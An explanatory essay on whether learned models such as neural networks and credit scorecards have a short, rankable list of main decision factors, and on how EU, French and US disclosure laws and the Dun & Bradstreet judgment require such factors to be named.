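# Do learned models have a few main decision factors that disclosure rules can name?

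## What counts as a decision factor in a learned model?

Disclosure laws for automated decisions require organisations to name the factors behind those decisions. A bank in the United States that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and an online platform in the European Union must publish the main parameters of the system that chooses what its users see. Lenders have long scored applicants with simple tables of points, and the main factors seem easy to read off such a table. Many lenders, employers and platforms now use learned models, whose rules nobody wrote by hand, and it is far from obvious that these models have a short list of main factors.

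### Models, weights and layers

A model here is a mathematical function that takes in information about a case and returns an output, such as the probability that a borrower will default, a place in a ranking or a line of text. Each piece of information it takes in, such as an income or a sentence of a CV, is an input. In a learned model, engineers choose only the general form of the function, and a procedure called training sets the numbers inside it, which are called weights. Typically, a computer runs the model on past cases, measures how far the outputs are from the known answers, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the binary*, describes weights as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behavior".

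A neural network is a learned model that computes in stages called layers, each made up of many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and g is the non-linear function. Each layer passes its activations to the next, and the last layer gives the output. A network with many layers is a deep neural network.

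After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations differ from case to case. Without the function g, all the layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and each input would have a single fixed effect on the output that anyone could look up.

Engineers also call the weights parameters, but the word can mean something else in law. The European Commission, answering questions about the EU's AI Act, quotes a passage on models with "at least a billion of parameters", and those are weights. In the EU's rules on how platforms and search engines rank businesses, however, a main parameter is a criterion, process or signal that feeds into the ranking, and a company must pick out a limited set of the most relevant ones. A criterion such as customer ratings may draw on millions of weights, and a single weight may play some part in applying every criterion, so a platform that published all its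 weights would not have disclosed its main parameters.

### Four places to look

Suppose an employer screens CVs with a language model, a neural network that reads and produces text, and the model rejects a candidate. Someone looking for the deciding factor could examine the inputs, the goals the designers set, the network's internal features, or the explanation the model generates.

A model's inputs are the most natural factors to consider first. A tester can delete the sentence about a two-year career gap from an application and see whether the model still rejects the candidate. Regulation B, the American rule on credit notices, uses factors of this kind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* requires a lender's stated reasons to match "the factors actually considered or scored".

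The designers' goal is different from the factors a model uses to pursue it. This employer, for example, may have trained the model to predict which candidates will stay longest in the job. The European Commission's *Annex 4*, which sets out the AI Act's list of technical documentation, covers both what a system is "designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters", where "parameters" could have either sense. A goal is easy to state, but it is the same for every candidate, so it cannot explain why this one was rejected. It also doesn't show which parts of a CV the model learned to rely on.

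A decision factor could also be an internal feature, a property that the network represents, usually as a pattern of activation across many units. A CV-screening network might respond to something like seniority, which it infers from job titles, dates and turns of phrase. Nobody designed or named that feature, and other features may match no human concept. If a rejection depended on such a feature, the feature can reasonably be called the decision factor, perhaps more so than any single sentence of the CV.

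The employer can also ask the model why it rejected the candidate. It might answer that the candidate lacks management experience. This self-explanation is another output of the network, and the computation that produced it may differ from the one that produced the rejection. The explanation could still be right, but the employer has to check it against something other than its plausibility.

So someone explaining a single rejection could, in good faith, name the career gap, the predicted length of service, the seniority pattern or the missing management experience as the main factor.

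### A whole system or one decision

A factor can also belong to a whole system or to a single decision. European platform law mostly concerns whole systems. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to set out the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what it suggests to users. An American credit notice, by contrast, concerns the refusal of one applicant.

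A list of the main factors in a model's decisions overall can be wrong for a particular applicant. Missed payments may be the input that best separates good borrowers from bad across all of a lender's loans, but an applicant who has never missed a payment cannot have been denied a loan for that reason. A past bankruptcy might affect only one application in a hundred, and so rank low on average, yet decide the outcome for the people who have one.

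### What a disclosable factor would need

For a notice to serve its purpose, the factors a company lists in it need five properties. The factors must be few. Regulation B sets no specific number, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The factors must also be rankable, because "main" and "principal" imply a comparison. They should be stable, so that people with nearly identical records get nearly identical reasons and routine retraining of the model does not reshuffle the list. Finally, they must be accurate and understandable to someone with no technical training.

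These demands can conflict. If forty inputs each contribute a little to a refusal, any list of four will be short but omit most of what caused it. An internal feature might accurately explain the refusal but have no name an applicant would recognise.

Accuracy is also hard to define. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it names what actually produced the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs the explanation names, and the explanation passes if the output stays the same. Another removes those inputs, and the explanation passes if the output changes. These tests can disagree, though neither is clearly wrong, when an applicant has two defects that are each enough for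 a refusal. An explanation that names only one defect passes the first test, because that defect alone still produces a refusal. It fails the second because the other defect also produces one.

### A scorecard with two main factors

Some of these problems arise even in the simplest models that lenders use, not only in neural networks. A traditional credit scorecard gives points for each characteristic of an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The points usually come from data, so the scorecard is a learned model too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the method. The lender sorts each characteristic into categories, gives each category a value based on how common it is among borrowers who defaulted compared with those who did not, and multiplies that value by a coefficient fitted to past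 loans.

A hypothetical scorecard has three inputs and a pass mark of 50. An applicant scores 35, so the lender rejects them. The table compares this applicant with one who has a perfect score and with the average approved applicant.

| | Applicant | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average approved applicant | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 29 | 9 |
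| Length of credit history | 5 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 90 | 55 | 54 | 19 |

Missed payments are the main factor and income comes last when shortfalls are measured from the maximum, but income is the main factor when they are measured from the average approved applicant. Both calculations use the same model and applicant, with nothing hidden, and in both columns the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap in total score. They differ only in the reference point, the case with which the decision is compared. Income outranks missed payments whenever the reference applicant's income points exceed their missed-payment points by more than 10. The difference is 14 for the average approved applicant and minus 5 for one with the maximum score.

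Lenders use different reference points. In the Wells Fargo paper *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) report that it is common to measure from the maximum or close to it, and suggest that something like the median would arguably be more reasonable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives two examples of acceptable methods: comparing the applicant with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The average approved applicant in the table, at 54, is close to the first of these averages. If the averages for all applicants were 21, 8 and 14, the shortfalls would be 1, 3 and 4, and missed payments would again have the largest shortfall. With three inputs, the lender could list them all and the order would hardly matter, but on a scorecard with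 twenty inputs and room for four reasons, the reference point determines which reasons the applicant sees.

A counterfactual, which states what would have changed the decision, can point to different factors than a comparison with approved applicants does. The applicant is 15 points short. Ten more points for income, the most that the scorecard allows, would bring the total to 45, which is still a refusal. Fifteen more points for either credit history or missed payments would have been enough. Income therefore leads in the comparison with approved applicants but is the only one of the three factors that could not have reversed the outcome by itself. A lender could also use the nearest passing score as its reference point, but Nair and colleagues see difficulties with this because the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and a reference that changes with each applicant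 is awkward to explain to many customers.

Some reference points are better than others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the standard for approval, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should show people where they fell short of qualifying. That seems right for credit notices, and it counts against measuring from a perfect score. But it does not identify a single reference point, because many different applicants are just above any pass mark.

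Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much that remaining freedom matters. They trained a model that combines many small decision trees on simulated credit records, then took 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with 50 others from just inside the cut-off, and then with those in the same band whose records were most similar according to the model. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which was known because the data were simulated, changed it for about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

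In the most pronounced case, which shows the same mechanism as the table, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit limit. The broader comparison group also used 53% on average, so the overdue account was the leading reason. Heavy use of credit became the leading reason when the applicant was compared with a more similar group, whose members all had overdue accounts but used only 27% of their limits on average. The 32% figure comes from simulated borrowers and one type of model, and real lenders may see a larger or smaller effect.

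Even a fully transparent scorecard has no main factor until someone chooses a reference point. Identifying a main factor in a neural network is harder because its inputs interact. The effect of a short credit history may depend on how much the applicant already owes, so there is no fixed column of points to subtract. The network's intermediate steps also come from training and have no labels, unlike the lines of a scorecard.

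## What do disclosure laws require companies to name?

None of the main disclosure laws sets a reference point for ranking factors. They use ordinary words such as "main", "principal" and "meaningful", whether the system is a table of points or a deep neural network. Some require a standing description of the whole system that affected people can read in advance, while others entitle a person to an explanation of a specific decision.

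| Law | What the organisation must describe | Key words | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 (EU) | How a platform selects and orders what users see | "main parameters", with reasons for their relative importance | In force |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 (EU) | How marketplaces and search engines rank businesses | "main parameters" and relative importance | Applies since 2020; Commission proposed repeal in November 2025 |
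| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 (EU) | Systems that manage platform workers | "main parameters" and their "relative importance" | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | An automated decision about the person asking | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A decision that rests on a high-risk AI system | "main elements of the decision taken" | Original start date 2 August 2026; Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules |
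| Code on relations between the public and the administration (France) | An administrative decision about one person | Parameters and, where applicable, their weighting | In force |
| Privacy regulations, section 7222 (California) | An automated decision about the person asking | How the system processed the person's information | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | An unfavourable decision that a tool influenced | The tool's role; August draft rules add "principal reason(s)" | Starts 1 January 2027; a court order suspends enforcement |

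### Main parameters of a whole system

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system and any options users have to change them. The platform must use these parameters to explain why the system suggests certain information to a user. It must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

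That last requirement fits a system whose rules somebody wrote. An engineer who decided that watch time should count for more than location can explain why, but in a learned system nobody made that decision. Watch time came to count for more because weighting it that way best predicted whatever the designers had trained the model to predict. A platform could truthfully give this reason for every parameter on its list, and users would learn very little from it.

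The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects companies that sell through marketplaces or depend on search engines for customers. A marketplace must state the main parameters of its ranking and why they matter more than other parameters. A search engine must publish the parameters that are "individually or collectively" most significant. The word "collectively" allows for a ranking in which many small signals matter only in combination, but the search engine must still name them. Neither marketplaces nor search engines have to disclose their algorithms. The Commission proposed repealing the regulation and argued that newer laws such as the Digital Services Act cover most of the same matters.

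The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, which use automated systems to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. These companies must tell workers which categories of data and main parameters the systems take into account, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences decisions. Stating the relative importance of parameters is harder than giving reasons for it. The directive also gives workers a right to an explanation of individual decisions, so it is partly a law on single cases. The precise duty depends on the legislation each country has enacted to implement the directive.

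All three laws rely on the factors being stable as well as few and rankable. A platform may retrain its model every day but leave its terms and conditions unchanged for a year, so the published list stays accurate only if the same criteria rank highest after each retraining. The list also has to be accurate for different users. A video service might rely mostly on viewing history for a long-standing user and on location for someone who joined that morning, and a single list of main parameters would then describe an average of the two.

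### Explanations of a single decision

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies to decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The phrase does not include the words "main" or "principal" or require a ranking. It also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover information that an organisation provides without waiting for a request. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this wording entitled people to an explanation of a particular decision or only a general description of the system.

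The wording of the AI Act's Article 86 is closer to "main factors". It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. An affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. But those elements are not necessarily the factors that determined the model's output. If a recruiter rejects someone after reading a score of 41 out of 100, the deployer might say that the score and a poor interview were the main elements, without explaining the score. A regulator could reasonably object that this explanation is not meaningful, but the wording does not rule it out.

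In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the article that classifies them. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so delaying their classification would in practice delay the right to an explanation too.

French administrative law requires more detail. When a public body bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, that person can request the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to their case. The body must also state how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used, where the data came from, and what operations it performed. "Weighting" here means how much a criterion counts, as in a points system for allocating housing, not the weights inside a neural network. An official could copy the parameters and weighting from a scorecard, but a neural network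 doesn't list how much each input counts. The words "where applicable" may excuse the official from supplying a weighting, in which case the person would receive the inputs without learning which mattered.

California's regulations have a similar gap. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the California and Colorado rules for the privacy association IAPP, the right of access requires a business to explain the system's purpose and how it used the system's output. The business must also explain how the system processed the person's information to generate that output, including "the parameters and the specific output itself". Because no word such as "main" limits the list, a business could name forty inputs without saying which ones mattered.

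The California rules also apply only when a business uses a model's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer with an opaque model can therefore avoid the duty by adding a reviewer who meets these conditions, without making the model any less opaque.

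### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading judgment on the GDPR's phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused to sign or extend the contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode Austria, had found the customer, CK, not creditworthy enough.

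CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to say more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council decided that the company had done enough, although it had provided nothing new. CK then took the council to Vienna's administrative court.

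The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

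The information the company had sent CK, including her score, indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had led the operator to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation of "equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the calculation that led to the refusal. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether a person in CK's position is entitled to enough information to check whether the explanation is true.

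On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in getting from CK's data to her credit profile. The judges based this wording partly on a comparison of language versions of the regulation, noting that the Czech word for "logic" can mean procedure and the Polish word can mean principles. They also relied on the purpose of the right, since people can contest an automated decision effectively only if they understand the reasons for it.

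Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company therefore could not comply by handing over a network's weights. Even if the operations are complex, the company must give an explanation that lets the person understand which of their data the system used and how the company applied its procedure and principles.

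The judges then suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This kind of counterfactual explanation makes the duty much easier to meet for a neural network, because a company can change an input, run the model again and report what happens without knowing anything about the network's internal features. The company also doesn't have to call any factor the main one. The lender with the hypothetical scorecard could say only that 15 more points for either credit history or missed payments would have reversed the refusal.

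However, the judges said only that the national court "could" accept such an explanation, and they did not say which changes a company has to report. A company can report them all when its model has three inputs, but when there are two hundred, which may also matter in combination, someone has to choose which changes to report. Two companies with the same model could choose differently.

The judges required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the result of the "actual" profiling differed from the one it had reported to CK. They also rejected the Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case, so CK may still not see the formula.

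### Principal reasons in Colorado

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers tools that process personal data and "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare. The bill requires that a person receive a "plain language description" of the tool's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary.

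The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* requires deployers to give the principal reasons for an outcome. Under draft Rule 6.4(B), they must describe those reasons accurately and "with specificity." Naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment is specific enough, but saying that the outcome rested on internal standards or policies is not. The notice must identify the kind of information behind the outcome, but it need not say whether the value was too high or too low, or by how much.

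Under two further clauses, a deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how its tool materially influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it cannot "accurately explain the principal reason(s)" for the tool's influence on an adverse outcome.

The draft goes beyond raw inputs only when a principal reason was an inference, in which case the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. In the department's example, an employer rejects an applicant because of socioeconomic status, which its tool inferred from employment history and location. If the tool computed a separate "socioeconomic status" score, the employer could easily report it. But in a deep network the same inference might exist only as an unlabelled internal feature, and the employer would not know it had an inference to disclose.

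The sample notices in the draft suggest that its writers had in mind systems with few inputs. In one example, a school's tool sets a scholarship using a student's income, bank statements and grades, and the notice gives all three as the principal reasons. The notices for a refused promotion and for a debt sent to collections also name every input that their examples mention, so no one has to rank the inputs. That approach would not work for a tool that reads whole CVs or thousands of transactions. The sample closest to such a tool concerns a school that predicts academic performance partly from applicants' social media accounts. Its notice cites "inferences about your future academic performance" from those accounts, but does not identify what in the accounts led to them.

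Other samples involve fixed cut-offs, which make the required principal reason easy to name. For example, a housing programme refuses a grant because the applicant's income is above its limit of $75,000. Somebody wrote that rule, it applies to everyone, and it is enough by itself to cause the refusal.

Colorado has since revised the draft. An interim version of 6 October put the test for material influence in Rule 6 and moved the disclosure rules to Rule 7. The Attorney General adopted a later version on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter on hiring, but the rules were not yet final on 3 December. The adopted rules keep the 30-day disclosure of the tool's role, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. The clauses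 on principal reasons may have changed since August, so the August wording shows what the regulator proposed, not necessarily what will bind companies in January.

Enforcement may also start late. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law that SB 26-189 replaced. Staney writes that a court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

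Much of the argument over the later drafts was about a different causal question: whether the tool influenced the human who made the decision. The October draft presumed that it had if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about a person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer might have reached the same conclusion independently, so the objection describes the test fairly, but a presumption is practical because nobody can observe how much a score swayed a recruiter. According to Staney, the adopted version still has a presumption, which an employer can rebut with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial other information and had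 the time and authority to do so. The August draft has no comparable shortcut for establishing which factors mattered inside the model.

### Which properties the laws depend on

The laws differ in how many of the five properties of a disclosable factor they need. In the table, "implied" means that the key provision does not state the property, but the duty would make little sense without it.

| Law | Few | Rankable | Stable | Accurate | Understandable |
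|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| GDPR | Concise, but no limit on factors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Partly | No | Implied | Yes |
| French code | No | Only where weightings exist | No | Implied | Yes |
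| California regulations | No | No | No | Implied | Yes |
| Colorado draft of August 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" applies where a deployer has to separate the main elements or principal reasons from the rest but does not have to rank them. Separating them still requires a measure of importance, and the first scorecard example showed how much the choice of main factors can depend on that measure.

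None of the provisions on single decisions requires that two people with nearly identical records receive nearly identical reasons. Applicants may still rely on similar consistency. Someone who learns that a short credit history led to a refusal, and waits two years to reapply, is assuming that the lender's next model will treat credit history in much the same way, but neither the GDPR nor the Colorado draft requires this.

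Accuracy is the least developed of the five. The Court of Justice requires the procedure "actually applied", and the Colorado draft requires an accurate account of the principal reasons, but neither text contains a test for accuracy. Such a test is necessary because, when an applicant has two defects that are each sufficient for refusal, a notice that names only one can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. A Colorado deployer would have no way to tell from the draft rule whether that notice was accurate.

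### Assuming that factors exist and requiring them

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act makes no provision for a recommender system without main parameters, because its drafters took for granted that every system has some. The same is true of the Platform-to-Business Regulation and the Platform Work Directive. A platform whose engineers could not identify a short list of main parameters would still have to publish one, because an empty section in the terms and conditions would be an obvious breach, while a misleading list might go unnoticed for years.

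The two Colorado clauses on unexplained tools instead allow a tool to be used only if its results can be explained. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers could no longer use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado unless its vendor could supply the principal reasons for each result. The burden falls mainly on the employer, because developers "should" supply instructions for determining the primary factors behind an output only "as appropriate".

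In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that a public body must have enough command of its algorithm to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and approval. This prohibition probably wouldn't cover a network that stays unchanged after training, provided officials approve each new version. Officials would still have to explain the network's decisions in detail.

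The GDPR and the AI Act lie somewhere between these positions. The Court of Justice did not prohibit any type of model, but companies cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. Many of them may avoid the consequences by giving counterfactual explanations. The AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. The instructions must describe a system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that some systems may have no such capacity.

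Evidence about neural networks therefore has different consequences under different laws. Suppose researchers showed that no short list of factors explained a hiring model's rejections. Under a law that assumes such factors exist, the employer's disclosure would be false to some degree, and a regulator would have to decide whether to tolerate it. Under the Colorado draft, the employer would have to stop using the model for those decisions or replace it with one it could explain.

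That consequence depends on someone noticing that the employer cannot explain the model. Almost any vendor can run a feature attribution method, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, and list the top four inputs. The notice would look complete, and an investigator could contest only its accuracy. But the lender with the three-input scorecard could name either income or missed payments as the principal reason and support either answer with correct arithmetic. To enforce the clause even against that lender, Colorado would have to specify a reference point.

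## Do equally accurate models rely on the same few inputs?

Some learned models fit the disclosure laws very well because anyone can see which factors they use. When the inputs are named columns in a table, such as income or prior offences, a short list of rules or a small table of points often predicts about as accurately as a deep neural network. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known argument for using these simpler models in high-stakes decisions.

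### Models short enough to read

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

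The two models have similar error rates on the Broward County data. Neither is very accurate, because the outcome is hard to predict. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS, 68% for a simple weighted sum of inputs (logistic regression) and 64% for the study's human participants.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

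where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing the error by at least one percentage point. A rule list also needs no reference point, unlike the scorecard, because the reason for a prediction is simply the rule that applied. It can still hide a second sufficient reason. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first rule, and the list stops there, although the third rule would have given the same result.

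Rudin prefers interpretable models to complex ones with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, nobody can tell whether a given defendant's case is one of them. Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

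Credit data provide a second example. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, tried seven types of model on the competition's 23 inputs, and their accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%. The most accurate was an interpretable model that combines several small scores into one. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. An additive model with 11 inputs, which converts each input to points using a separate curve and adds up the points, also reached about 72%.

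### When a simple model is enough

These results have a theoretical explanation. If a large and varied collection of complex models all predict almost equally well, some simple models probably do too, because simple functions can closely approximate many complex ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this must be true.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why collections of equally accurate models are often large. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so past outcomes depend a good deal on chance. A flexible model fits the chance variation along with the real pattern and then does badly on new cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share comes close to the best achievable accuracy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon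 Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) contrasts such problems with recognising objects in photographs, where two identical images always show the same object. Complex networks dominate there because the answers depend little on chance and there is a great deal of detail to learn.

"Simple" has to include more than weighted sums, however. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, came close to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on one dataset (0.782 against 0.815). On another it was far behind (0.358 against 0.974), while a single decision tree reached 0.932. On a third, even the tree fell well short (0.448 against 0.638). Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for yes-or-no predictions,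 so a deployer would have to try several.

A model with an interpretable form can still be hard to read. Some additive models include terms for pairs of inputs, which can be shown as contour plots. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these plots are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Restricting each pair term to a single smooth bump reduced accuracy only slightly on six datasets.

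Opaque models have also become much more accurate on tables since Rudin first made the argument. The newest are tabular foundation models, networks that a vendor trains in advance on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives the network a table of past loans and their outcomes, along with a new application, and the network predicts the new loan's outcome without any change to its weights. *TabArena* (2025) rated an early model of this kind, TabPFNv2, below well-tuned decision-tree methods. By November 2026, foundation models led the field. The leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) lists Kumo-Tabular at 1,957 and TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859.

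*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that the scale gives a rating of 1,000 to a standard method that averages many decision trees, and that a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of comparisons. The ratings don't measure the size of the wins, but the same leaderboard shows that the best method for each dataset had on average 13% less error than TabPFN-2.6, an older foundation model, and 4% less than Kumo-Tabular. A 13% reduction would lower an error of 20% to 17.4%. Gains like that matter to a lender, and where they occur, Rudin's stricter proposal would not apply, because the interpretable model no longer performs equally well. But the average covers 51 varied datasets, so the gain could be much smaller for outcomes as uncertain as loan default.

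### Images, text and long histories

The case for short models depends on inputs that mean something individually, which pixels do not. The same position may show a bird's eye in one photograph and sky in the next, so no rule about that position could identify a bird. Rudin accepts that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". Words carry more meaning than pixels, but "managed" counts differently in "managed a team of twelve" and "was managed by a team of twelve". In a long history of clicks or purchases, one event rarely matters, but a pattern across hundreds may matter a lot.

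Researchers can make image models partly interpretable by other means. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Its explanation consists of the comparisons it actually computes, and such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But these comparisons would be hard to turn into the kind of reason that a rejected applicant receives.

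CV screening combines the two kinds of problem. Reading the text takes a complex network, but how long a candidate will stay in a job is as uncertain as whether a borrower will repay. An employer could therefore use a language model only to fill in a table, with columns such as years of experience and longest career gap, and then apply a short scorecard to the table. Candidates could check each entry against their own CV. The columns would be a complete list of the factors the scorecard could use, though leaving out other information might make it less accurate.

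### The same accuracy from different factors

The abundance of good models that makes simple ones likely also creates a difficulty for disclosure. Suppose a lender uses two inputs, an applicant's card debt (D) and the share of their credit limit in use (U), each measured in standard deviations above the average. People with high debt usually use much of their limit, so the two inputs carry nearly the same signal. Two models turn them into a risk score:

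- Model A: 0.9D + 0.1U
- Model B: 0.1D + 0.9U

An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both debt and credit use gets a score of 2 from either model, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1. Debt contributes 1.8 of the 2 points in model A and 0.2 in model B, measured from the average applicant. The lender would name debt as the main factor if it used model A and credit use if it used model B.

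The two models fit the past data almost equally well. If the best possible formula weights the inputs equally and their correlation is 0.95, each model's mean squared error is 0.32 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.016 above the minimum. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the excess would be 0.32, twenty times as large. But the models can lead to different decisions for the applicant. Suppose the card issuer raises the applicant's limit, so that U falls to the average while the debt stays the same. The score is then 1.8 in model A, which still means a refusal, and 0.2 in model B, which means an approval.

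*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) distinguishes two ways equally accurate models can differ. They can reach their outputs differently (procedural multiplicity), and they can also give different outputs for some people (predictive multiplicity). The paper cites two credit models that made identical predictions on every case in the data, although one model's predictions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments.

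The formal definition starts from a loss L, which measures how wrong a model's output is on a case. Given a class of models F, a reference model f₀ and a small tolerance ε, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the set of near-optimal models as

R(ε) = { f in F : expected L(f) ≤ expected L(f₀) + ε }.

In practice f₀ is often the best model available. Researchers call R(ε) the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give four different accounts of a killing. Models A and B belong to it if ε is at least 0.016. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ and a squared-error loss, either input's coefficient can move by √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) in each direction before the model leaves the set. At a correlation of 0.95, that range is 3.2 times as wide as for uncorrelated inputs.

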